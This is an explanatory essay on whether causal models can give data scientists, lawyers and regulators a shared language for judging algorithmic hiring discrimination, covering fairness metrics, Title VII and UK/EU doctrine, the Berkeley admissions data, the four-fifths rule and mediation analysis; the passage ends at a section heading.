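# Whether a common causal language can bridge data scientists, lawyers and regulators in assessing algorithmic discrimination

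## What do data scientists, lawyers and regulators mean by discrimination?

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software that makes or guides decisions about people treats them worse, or leaves them worse off, along lines such as race, sex, age or disability. Researchers have studied it most in hiring, lending, criminal justice and health care. Most statutes that forbid discrimination are older than the software but still apply to it. Data scientists, lawyers and regulators all work on the problem, but they look for different things. Several authors have therefore proposed a shared vocabulary based on causal models, which are diagrams and equations that record what influences what.

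Suppose a company uses a program to choose which applicants to interview, and it selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. A data scientist will want to know how large the gap is, and by which measure. A lawyer will want to know whether the gap is unlawful, which depends on how it arose and how the company can defend it. A regulator must consider thousands of companies, so it asks what each must test before using such a program and what each must report afterwards.

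In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. He claimed that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). A federal judge has since refused to dismiss discrimination claims in the case, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

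### How large is the gap?

The program selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women, a difference of ten percentage points. The impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) is 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold of the American four-fifths rule of thumb. The difference and the ratio are both fairness metrics, which compare a model's decisions or errors across groups. Dozens of others exist, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) sorts the common ones into three families.

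Let A be the protected attribute, a characteristic the law forbids discriminating on, with A = 0 for men and A = 1 for women. Let Ŷ be the program's decision, with Ŷ = 1 if it selects the applicant, and let Y be the outcome the program is meant to predict, with Y = 1 if the applicant would do the job well. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is then the share of men whom the program selects.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

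P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The program fails this test. The test can be applied without information about who is qualified, which is both its appeal and its weakness. As Carey and Wu point out, a firm could pass it by choosing carefully among the men and picking women at random.

Equalized odds takes qualification into account. Among people who would do the job well, the program must select the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would not:

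P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Suppose that 400 of the men and 200 of the women would do the job well. The program selects 240 of those men and 120 of those women, 60% in each case. It also selects 60 of the 600 other men and 80 of the 800 other women, 10% in each case. The program is fair by this standard.

Calibration concerns what a score means. If the program gives each applicant a score R, then people with the same score should have the same chance of success whichever group they belong to:

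P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1), for every score r

When the program gives only a yes or no, the corresponding test compares the shares of selected men and selected women who would succeed. Of the 300 men selected, 240 would succeed (80%), compared with 120 of the 200 women (60%), so the program fails this test. To raise the women's figure to 80% while still selecting the same 120 capable women, it could select only 30 of the 800 other women. Its rate of mistaken selections would then fall to under 4% for women but stay at 10% for men, which would violate equalized odds.

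The conflict between the two standards is general. Carey and Wu cite proofs that a model can meet versions of both only if the groups succeed at equal rates or its predictions are perfect. The conflict first drew wide attention in an argument over COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica correctly found that its false positive rates differed by race, while other researchers correctly found that its predictions were about equally reliable for each group.

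Y is also difficult to measure in practice. An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it cannot compute equalized odds from its own records without further assumptions. Its proxy for good performance may also be poor. Carey and Wu describe a health-care program that used patients' expected costs to measure how sick they were. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so less money was spent on them. Only 17.7% of the patients the program identified for extra help were Black, a share that would have been 46.5% without the bias.

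None of these metrics identifies why outcomes differ. A program might mark down any CV that mentions a women's college, or it might rank people by a licence that the job requires and fewer women hold. Lawyers treat these as different cases, but both could produce the same figures of 300 and 200.

### Is it unlawful?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers from refusing to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Separate statutes cover age and disability. Claimants can sue under two legal theories.

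Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and American courts usually describe it as intentional discrimination. Employers rarely state such a motive, so courts have developed a procedure for inferring it. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the usual version. The claimant must show that she belongs to a protected group and was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and then kept the job open or gave it to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, which the claimant has to prove is a pretext. Claims of this kind seldom succeed against algorithms, because a developer who wanted to discriminate would not need to give the program an applicant's race or sex when postcodes, schools and hobbies carry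 much of the same information.

Disparate impact covers a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court created the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that had introduced aptitude tests on the very day Title VII took effect. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A case runs in three steps:

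1. The claimant shows that a particular practice, here the selection program, causes the disparity.
2. The employer must then prove business necessity, which in the statute's words means that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that would serve the same need with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

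Machine learning complicates each of these steps. A claimant must normally tie the disparity to one specific practice, and it is unclear what that would be in a model with hundreds of inputs. However, Title VII allows a court to treat a decision process as a single practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. At the second step, employers can defend a test by showing that it predicts job performance. Machine learning models are built to predict, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report a concern that almost any model with a plausible target would pass. The claimant must then propose an alternative without inside knowledge of the business.

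American law also limits what the data scientist may do about a gap. In the example, the quickest way to reach demographic parity is to lower the pass mark for women, but Title VII expressly forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam because Black firefighters passed at a lower rate than white ones and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The U.S. Supreme Court held that discarding the results itself violated Title VII. The ruling's reach is disputed. The law professor Pauline Kim, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report, stresses that the firefighters had already spent time and money preparing for the exam. On that view, an employer who redesigns a program before anyone has relied on it faces less legal risk.

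British and European law makes a similar distinction. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination is applying a provision, criterion or practice to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. The European Union's equality directives of 2000 use much the same scheme. These doctrines differ from disparate treatment and disparate impact in ways that matter for an algorithm.

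Direct discrimination in Britain does not require intent. An employer can discriminate directly with good motives or without noticing, so using a program that takes sex as an input may be direct discrimination. Direct discrimination also has almost no general defence, with age the main exception. To justify indirect discrimination, the employer must show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Courts usually consider whether a less harmful practice would have achieved the same aim, so it is largely up to the employer to show that no such alternative existed, whereas in the United States the claimant has to show that one did.

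### What must firms test and report?

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that enforces Title VII, has relied on investigations, lawsuits and guidance. American regulators do not approve hiring practices in advance. The EEOC's best-known guidance, the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, explains how to check a selection procedure for unequal effects. The guidelines are not binding law, but many employers follow them. Some newer rules require testing. New York City requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit, with published impact ratios, for certain automated hiring tools. The European Union's AI Act classes many recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for bias.

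US federal policy has moved the other way in 2026. In June the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional, on the ground that they push employers towards hiring by race. According to the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose, while a claimant must prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative. This is much harder on claimants than the text of Title VII, under which an employer who cannot prove business necessity loses even if no one proposes an alternative.

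The DOJ opinion does not change the statute, and private claimants can still sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Claims under state law also remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

Employers' duty to report workforce demographics is also in question. In July the EEOC voted to scrap a 60-year-old rule on workforce diversity reports (Savage and Olson, 2026, *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule*). The law firm Seyfarth notes that the vote was two to one and does not by itself end the reports. Commissioner Kotagal defended collecting demographic data partly because disparate impact analysis depends on it. California still requires private employers with 100 or more workers to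 report pay by race and sex each year, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*. An employer's duty to collect demographic data may therefore depend on where it operates. Without that data, data scientists cannot compute their metrics and no one can take the first step of a disparate impact claim.

### Causal graphs and counterfactuals

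A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Each arrow is a claim about the world, and so is the decision to leave one out. Three patterns in these graphs come up often in arguments about discrimination.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Suppose women take more career breaks than men, and the program marks applicants down for breaks:

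sex → career break → score

Comparing only men and women with identical work histories would remove this part of the gap from the analysis. Whether it should be removed is a legal and moral question that the graph cannot settle.

A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Imagine that the company's branches decide for themselves whether to use the program, and that the branches using it hire fewer women. That looks damning. But perhaps the engineering branches were the keenest to adopt it, and they had few female applicants to begin with:

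use of the program ← type of job → share of women hired

Here the analyst should compare branches that hire for the same type of job. Otherwise she may blame the program for a difference that existed before it was introduced.

A collider is a variable that two others influence. Suppose half the applicants of each sex are capable, and managers hire all of the capable people but also wave through half of the less capable men:

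sex → hired ← ability

Every woman on the staff is now capable, compared with two-thirds of the men. An analyst who looks only at employees will find that the women are better workers, but the selection process created that difference, which did not exist among applicants. Adding variables to an analysis, or narrowing it to people with something in common, can therefore hide a disparity or create one, depending on the arrows in the causal diagram.

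A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. An example is "This applicant, whom the program rejected with a score of 61, would have passed if she had been a man." By contrast, "Women with career breaks get lower scores" is an observation. Nobody can check a counterfactual directly, because nobody sees the same applicant as both a woman and a man. Analysts instead estimate what would have happened using a structural causal model, which is a causal graph with equations for how each variable is produced. They work out which background conditions fit the applicant's record, change her sex in the model and recalculate her score.

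The answer to "what if she had been a man?" depends on what else changes with her sex. If only the entry for sex changes and her career break stays, she may well score 61 again. If her work history changes too, she might have had no break and scored 68. Lawyers arguing disparate treatment usually hold every other fact of the case fixed. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think that changing the attribute alone is a brittle test. Two experts could thus answer the question differently while agreeing about every fact in the file.

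### The proposal

Causal models could give data scientists, lawyers and regulators a common set of questions and terms. In the hiring example, they would begin by agreeing on a causal graph. The data scientist would report how much of the ten-point gap is due to each path from sex to selection. The lawyer would argue about which paths amount to disparate treatment and which involve a practice that the company must justify. The regulator could ask firms to submit the graph and its assumptions along with their impact ratios. The law already gives this idea some support, since Title VII refers to decisions made "because of" sex and to a practice that "causes" a disparate impact.

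To succeed, the proposal would have to meet three requirements. The translation must be accurate, so that a quantity in the model corresponds to what a court has to decide, in Britain and Europe as well as in the United States. It must also yield usable evidence, which means that claimants can get the data and that the findings hold up when an opponent draws a different causal diagram. Finally, it should improve both the outcomes of disputes and the trust of the people these programs are used to assess. Disputes leave plenty of room for improvement, since only four of every 100 American discrimination plaintiffs who litigate to a conclusion obtain any relief, according to figures from the law professor Katie Eyer that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote.

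## Can a statistical fairness metric serve as a legal standard?

Efforts to express discrimination as a number are older than machine learning. After Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, researchers who designed tests for schools and employers looked for a formula that would show whether a test was unfair, often to Black candidates. By the mid-1970s they had several formulas and knew that these contradicted one another. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) recount in *Fair Enough?* that the work had mostly stopped a few years later. This was probably in part because nobody had settled what counts as unfair discrimination.

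Computer scientists returned to the problem in the 2010s and borrowed legal terms for their own formulas. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, objected that the terms had changed meaning. In machine learning papers, disparate treatment meant that a model uses the protected attribute, and disparate impact meant that outcomes differ between groups. American courts look for intent in disparate treatment cases, but software has no intent of its own. In disparate impact cases, showing a difference in outcomes is only the claimant's first step. Xiang and Raji also pointed out that American law protects men and white people from sex and race discrimination too, while machine learning papers often assumed that the protected group was the disadvantaged one.

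A fairness metric can be good evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim, but it is a poor substitute for the whole legal test. The standard illustration is a set of university admissions figures from 1973.

### The Berkeley admissions data

In the autumn of 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, had 12,763 applicants for graduate study. It admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The impact ratio was 0.78, just below the four-fifths line. Three researchers, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, then examined the decisions department by department, since the departments had made them, and most of the gap disappeared. The six largest departments show how, in figures from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*:

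| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But more than half of the men, and only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If men and women had spread their applications across the departments in the same way, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have got in, according to a University of Pennsylvania calculation. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The four-fifths rule flags a disadvantage to women when applied to the six departments together, but when applied to each department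 separately it flags only department A, where the disadvantage is to men.

If these had been jobs, a woman who accused a hiring committee of disparate treatment would find little support in the departmental figures. But she could start from the overall gap if she challenged the employer's decision to open so few posts in the departments where women apply, and the employer would then have to justify that decision.

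Bickel and his co-authors saw no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees, but they wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes this passage to argue that one can still judge the outcome unfair because of whatever shaped the choice of department. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) likewise treats the question of discrimination as far from resolved.

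Authors disagree on what to call department choice in the Berkeley case, and the label changes the conclusion. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, presents the case as an example of omitted variable bias, which he also calls confounding, while Regoli and colleagues call department choice a mediator. An analyst who wants to know the effect of sex should remove the influence of a confounder, so if department choice is a confounder, the overall gap is misleading and the departmental figures give the true answer. If it is a mediator, the overall gap is a real effect of sex that runs through the choice of department, and adjusting for department removes part of what the analyst set out to measure. Mediator is the better word, because nobody's choice of department affects their sex. Whether the path through department should count as discrimination is a separate question, and *The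 Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) notes that including it or leaving it out leads to contradictory conclusions.

The departmental figures can also mislead, as the statistician William Kruskal pointed out to Bickel in the 1970s. For example, women might apply to a department only if they already have strong technical training, while half of the men who apply lack it. If the committee admits 60% of the well-trained men, 20% of the other men and 40% of the women, men and women have the same admission rate, 40%, although a well-trained woman has a much lower chance than an equally well-trained man. Training influences both the choice of department and the committee's decision, so anyone who compares rates within departments without accounting for it will miss the discrimination.

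Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, worked out what the figures can prove if hidden factors of this kind exist. Let D be the department, let Ŷ = 1 mean admission and let A be the applicant's sex. If sex has no direct influence on the committees, then for every department d:

max P(D = d, Ŷ = 1 | A = a) + max P(D = d, Ŷ = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1

The first maximum is the larger of two figures, the share of all men who both applied to that department and got in, and the same share for women. The second is the equivalent for rejections. A sum above 1 would show that sex directly affected decisions, provided the other assumptions hold, while a sum below 1 shows only that an innocent explanation is possible.

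The largest sum in the Berkeley data is about 0.32, for department C. Bhadane and colleagues found no violation in a million simulated draws and concluded that the fairness of the process is "undecidable" from these data. But the test had almost no chance of finding a violation. Even if department C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been only 0.44, because applicants were spread over so many departments.

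### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, which the government now plans to withdraw. Enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. Regoli and colleagues note that people often overlook the EEOC's caveats. A smaller gap can still count as disparate impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the sample is small.

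The impact ratio does not account for sample size. The gap in the hiring example, with 1,000 applicants of each sex, is about five standard deviations from what chance would produce. A company that selected three of ten men and two of ten women would have the same impact ratio of 0.67, but chance could easily explain it. Judges therefore give more weight to tests of statistical significance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the U.S. Supreme Court referred to a gap of "two or three" standard deviations, which is not a precise threshold. Significance tests can also flag very small gaps when samples are large. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 30% and 29% differ by nearly five standard deviations.

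Lawyers must also decide which population to use for comparison. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of firefighters who serve Brooklyn, whom a court could compare with the population of Brooklyn or of New York City as a whole. Some claims have failed because the claimant chose too broad a population. The choice depends on the facts and the statute, so no formula can determine it in advance.

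Computer scientists turned the rule into a formula anyway. In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having disparate impact whenever:

P(Ŷ = 1 | minority group) / P(Ŷ = 1 | majority group) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and colleagues list how this definition differs from the guidelines. It defines disparate impact by a measure that agencies generally regard as evidence. It extends an employment rule to any yes-or-no decision, including loans and bail. It also uses the majority group as the comparison, while the guidelines use the group with the highest rate. Suppose a company selects 20% of its white applicants, who are the majority, and 30% of its Asian applicants. The new formula gives 1.5, which passes, while the original rule gives 0.67 and flags a disadvantage to white applicants.

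The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. In the hiring example, the company rejects 70% of the men and 80% of the women. The ratio of those rates is 0.875, so the same decisions that fail when the analyst compares selection rates would pass if the analyst compared rejection rates.

Fairness toolkits spread the formula further. Watkins and colleagues examined seven in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Of these, Aequitas also applied it to other metrics, such as false positive rates, and Audit-AI's documentation described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". The seventh, Microsoft's Fairlearn, suggested no threshold. It had more than half of the downloads they counted, so fewer users met the error than the number of toolkits would suggest. Even so, they found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and then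 taken 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes replacing the fixed threshold with tests that adapt to the size of each group and report the smallest gap the data could reveal. An auditor could then say that there are too few older Black women among the applicants to judge, instead of recording a pass or raising a false alarm. These tests account for chance, but a court would still have to decide how large a genuine gap it will tolerate, and for what reasons.

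### Keeping or changing existing inequality

Demographic parity and equalized odds can give opposite results for the same program, as they did in the hiring example. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, calls a metric bias-preserving if a model that predicted its target without error would always satisfy it, because such a model reproduces any bias in the data. Equalized odds and calibration are bias-preserving. Metrics that a perfect model could fail, such as demographic parity, are bias-transforming.

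Suppose the company trains its program on its managers' past decisions, and the managers hired 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. A program that copied all of those decisions would satisfy equalized odds, because among both men and women it would select everyone the managers had hired and nobody they had rejected. The impact ratio would still be 0.67, and any prejudice in the managers' decisions would carry over to the program's.

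Their main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to predict students' A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced the cancellation of exams. The algorithm relied partly on earlier results at each student's school, so strong students at weak schools could not get grades much higher than previous students had. This particularly hurt poorer students and those from ethnic minorities. The algorithm worked well when judged by how closely it matched past results. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to what teachers had predicted.

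Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people in Europe. They argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that hold groups back as well as stopping new discrimination. They also find that some of the tests European courts use for indirect discrimination match demographic parity. A firm that prefers a bias-preserving metric should therefore expect to justify the disparity that remains.

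This goes further than current law, since they acknowledge that no clear and general duty to take preventive measures exists yet. Their classification also leaves out the quality of the target. Past hiring decisions are a suspect target, but if the program predicted actual job performance, and the company had measured it well, a difference between the groups might be what an American court would accept as job-related. Whether to preserve the pattern in the data depends on how it arose, which neither type of metric measures.

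One compromise is conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across protected groups among people who are alike in some respect that the employer may legitimately consider, such as length of employment. Ferrara has developed a test of this kind for ranking systems whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. Someone must still choose the legitimate characteristics, and that choice can determine the result. Regoli and colleagues observe that if any characteristic that improves prediction counts as legitimate, hardly any indirect discrimination is left to find.

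### Correcting a gap

An employer with an impact ratio of 0.67 may want to raise it. Many of the toolkits offer a "disparate impact remover", which edits the model's data so that the groups look alike. Two applicants with the same test score can then receive different edited scores because one is a woman. Title VII bans adjusting scores by sex as well as using separate cut-offs, so a rejected man would have an obvious argument that the correction was disparate treatment.

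A poor result on a fairness metric is a weak defence against that argument. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the New Haven firefighters' case, minority candidates passed the promotion exams at about half the rate of white candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate impact case. A significant statistical disparity alone fell far short of that standard. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

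University admissions followed a similar pattern. When Xiang and Raji wrote in 2019, universities could consider race as one factor among many but could not award a fixed number of points for it. A developer who copied that approach would have had to keep the role of race vague, which is the opposite of what computer scientists recommend. In 2023 the Supreme Court largely ended race-conscious admissions. In the Partnership on AI's *To Prevent Algorithmic Bias, Legal and Technical Definitions around Algorithmic Fairness*, Xiang warned that the law might fail to treat a biased algorithm as discriminatory but condemn an attempt to correct it.

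Leaving the protected attribute out of the model does not solve the problem either. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected attributes or close proxies for them. The regulator had mistaken a technical property for a legal one. Xiang and Raji objected that the list of inputs does not show whether a causal connection exists. For example, a hiring program that does not use applicants' sex as an input can still lower a woman's score for a career break.

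Employers face less legal risk if they use protected attributes for testing and keep them out of individual decisions. An employer could build several versions of its hiring program, measure the disparity in each, and adopt one that reduces the disparity and predicts performance equally well. The risk is lower because every applicant faces the same rule, although someone could still object that the employer chose that rule with sex in mind.

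### The case for metrics

An auditor who has the decisions and each applicant's group can calculate a fairness metric such as the impact ratio in minutes, and anyone with the same records can check the arithmetic. They do not first have to agree on a causal graph. Software is also easier to audit than human decision-makers, because an auditor can rerun the same program on as many applications as she likes.

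This is enough to decide where to look. Watkins and colleagues strongly criticise misuse of the four-fifths rule, but describe its proper role as a tool for regulators with limited resources, working outside the courts. The Berkeley case supports them, because the overall gap prompted the inquiry that explained it. At this stage, a false reassurance is more serious than a false alarm, which wastes some time and money. Ferrara describes how a model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the selection rates are equal even though the model treats the groups differently.

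Fairness metrics are also easy to abuse when firms choose which ones to report. Dozens exist, so a company can publish the one that makes it look best, a practice known as fairwashing. A regulator can prevent this by specifying which metric firms must use.

### What regulators require

New York City has named a metric, the impact ratio. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires yearly bias audits for employers that rely heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion. The auditor must be independent, and the published impact ratios must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

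The law requires employers to publish their impact ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 complies by publishing it. The employer does not have to explain or reduce the disparity, although the published figure could help someone bring a claim under another statute.

Few employers appear to publish audit reports. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers in a 2024 study and found only 18 reports. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or has no covered tool. Enforcement has also been weak. The city's agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to their December 2025 report.

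Colorado's 2024 statute would have required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and in May the governor signed a narrower replacement that is mainly about notice, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

The new law applies from 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes its main duties in *A view from DC*. A company must tell people that it uses an automated system for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. If a decision goes against someone, the company must describe the system's role and let them request corrections to wrong data. The duties he describes are procedural, and none requires the company to calculate a gap between groups.

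Colorado's law contains a causal test, but it concerns the effect of the software's output rather than the effect of the applicant's race or sex. The law's duties apply only if the output "materially influences" the decision, which means that it was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Whether race or sex contributed to a rejection remains a question for discrimination claims under existing statutes. According to a BillTrack50 summary from shortly before final passage, the bill created no new private lawsuits but clarified how to assign fault in discrimination cases.

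The details of the rules were still unsettled in October, when the state published an interim draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have too little time to comply. The state attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that the promise does not bind the attorney general later.

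The EU AI Act also requires a process. Under Article 10, providers must examine data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The article specifies no metric or threshold, but it does help with measurement by letting providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

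To comply, a provider must judge which flaws in the data are likely to lead to discrimination, which is a causal question. Article 10 gives no method for answering it. When lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024, they set August 2026 as the date the rules would start to apply to recruitment systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest because the supporting technical standards were late.

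The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been developing one of those standards, draft prEN 18283, on managing bias. Compliance is voluntary, but once the Commission has approved the standard and published its reference, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Most providers will therefore have good reason to use whatever measures of bias it recommends. If it favours equalized odds over demographic parity, or the reverse, a technical committee will in practice have made a choice that the legislators left open.

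## How does a causal model divide a disparity into parts the law can judge?

A fairness metric measures the size of a gap. With a causal model, an analyst can also split the gap according to how it arises. Suppose an employer hires 38% of applicants from group 0 and 22% of applicants from group 1, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58. Its managers favour people with a vocational certificate, which is more common in group 0:

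| | Hold the certificate | Hired with it | Hired without it | Hired overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60% | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Group 1 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 22% |

Fewer members of group 1 hold the certificate. The employer also hires them less often than members of group 0 with the same certificate status. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume no confounding, meaning that no hidden factor influences more than one of the three variables.

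### The model and the do-operator

In addition to its equations, a structural causal model contains background variables, which stand for everything outside the model, and the probabilities of their values. Let A be the applicant's group, let W = 1 if the applicant holds the certificate, and let Ŷ = 1 if the employer hires the applicant. Two equations reproduce the table:

W = 1 if U₁ < 0.6 − 0.2A, otherwise W = 0

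Ŷ = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 − 0.1A + 0.3W, otherwise Ŷ = 0

The background variables U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that vary from applicant to applicant. U₁ might stand for luck in finding a training course, and U₂ for luck on the day of the interview. A certificate holder from group 1 gets the job if U₂ is below 0.4, which happens 40% of the time.

The do-operator describes an intervention, so do(A = 1) means setting A to 1 for every applicant and leaving the other equations unchanged. P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)) is the hiring rate if everyone belonged to group 1, whereas P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) is the hiring rate among people who actually do. Both are 0.22 here because there is no confounding. They would differ if, for example, members of group 1 happened to be younger and the employer preferred older applicants. Nobody can carry out this intervention on someone's race or sex, and philosophers disagree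 about whether it makes sense to imagine it.

We can also apply the equations to individuals. An applicant with U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.3 would hold the certificate and get the job as a member of group 0. As a member of group 1 she would have neither, but she would still get the job if she kept the certificate, so she would be rejected because she lacks it. Another applicant, with U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = 0.45, would hold the certificate in either group but get the job only in group 0, so her rejection in group 1 would be due to how the employer treats that group.

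### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal effects average such comparisons over all applicants. Ŷ(a, W(b)) is the decision an applicant would receive if the employer treated her as a member of group a but her certificate status were what it would have been in group b.

The total effect is the change in the hiring rate when everyone moves from group 0 to group 1 and certificates change accordingly:

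TE = P(Ŷ(1, W(1)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0, W(0)) = 1) = 0.22 − 0.38 = −0.16

The direct effect, or natural direct effect in full, is the change when the employer treats everyone as a member of group 1 but they keep the certificates they would have had in group 0:

NDE = P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0, W(0)) = 1) = (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1) − 0.38 = −0.10

The indirect effect is the change when people hold certificates at group 1's rate but the employer still treats them as members of group 0:

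NIE = P(Ŷ(0, W(1)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0, W(0)) = 1) = (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) − 0.38 = −0.06

Nobody observes Ŷ(1, W(0)), but if there is no confounding, the analyst can calculate its average from ordinary records by combining group 1's hiring rates with group 0's share of certificates.

A model with several mediators allows a finer split. Suppose the employer also considers R, the applicant's postcode. The path-specific effect through the certificate alone is:

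P(Ŷ(0, W(1), R(0)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(0, W(0), R(0)) = 1)

Only certificates change in this comparison, and postcodes and the employer's treatment of the group stay as they are for group 0. A lawyer can then argue about the certificate without having to defend or attack the use of postcodes.

### Is the certificate job-related?

If the employer can prove that the job requires the skills the certificate shows, it has a defence for the six points that result from differences in who holds the certificate. That defence does not cover the other ten points, which are a difference between applicants with the same certificate status, and a claimant would present them as evidence of disparate treatment. If the employer hired members of group 1 at the rates in group 0's row, it would hire 32% of them, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold.

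The employer could also remove the direct effect by lowering group 0's rates to match group 1's. The gap would again be six points, but the hiring rates would be 28% and 22%, and their ratio of 0.79 would be just below the four-fifths threshold.

If the certificate is unrelated to the job, all sixteen points are open to challenge, and the ratio of 0.84 is falsely reassuring. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap between 38% and 32% is nearly three standard deviations from the zero gap expected by chance. A claimant could argue that an unjustified preference for certificates caused the gap.

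The employer may lose even if the certificate is job-related, because the claimant can still propose a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose 60% of group 0 and 55% of group 1 would pass a skills test that predicts performance as well as the certificate does. If the employer gave the test the same weight as the certificate and treated the groups alike, the ratio would be 0.96.

### When the parts do not add up

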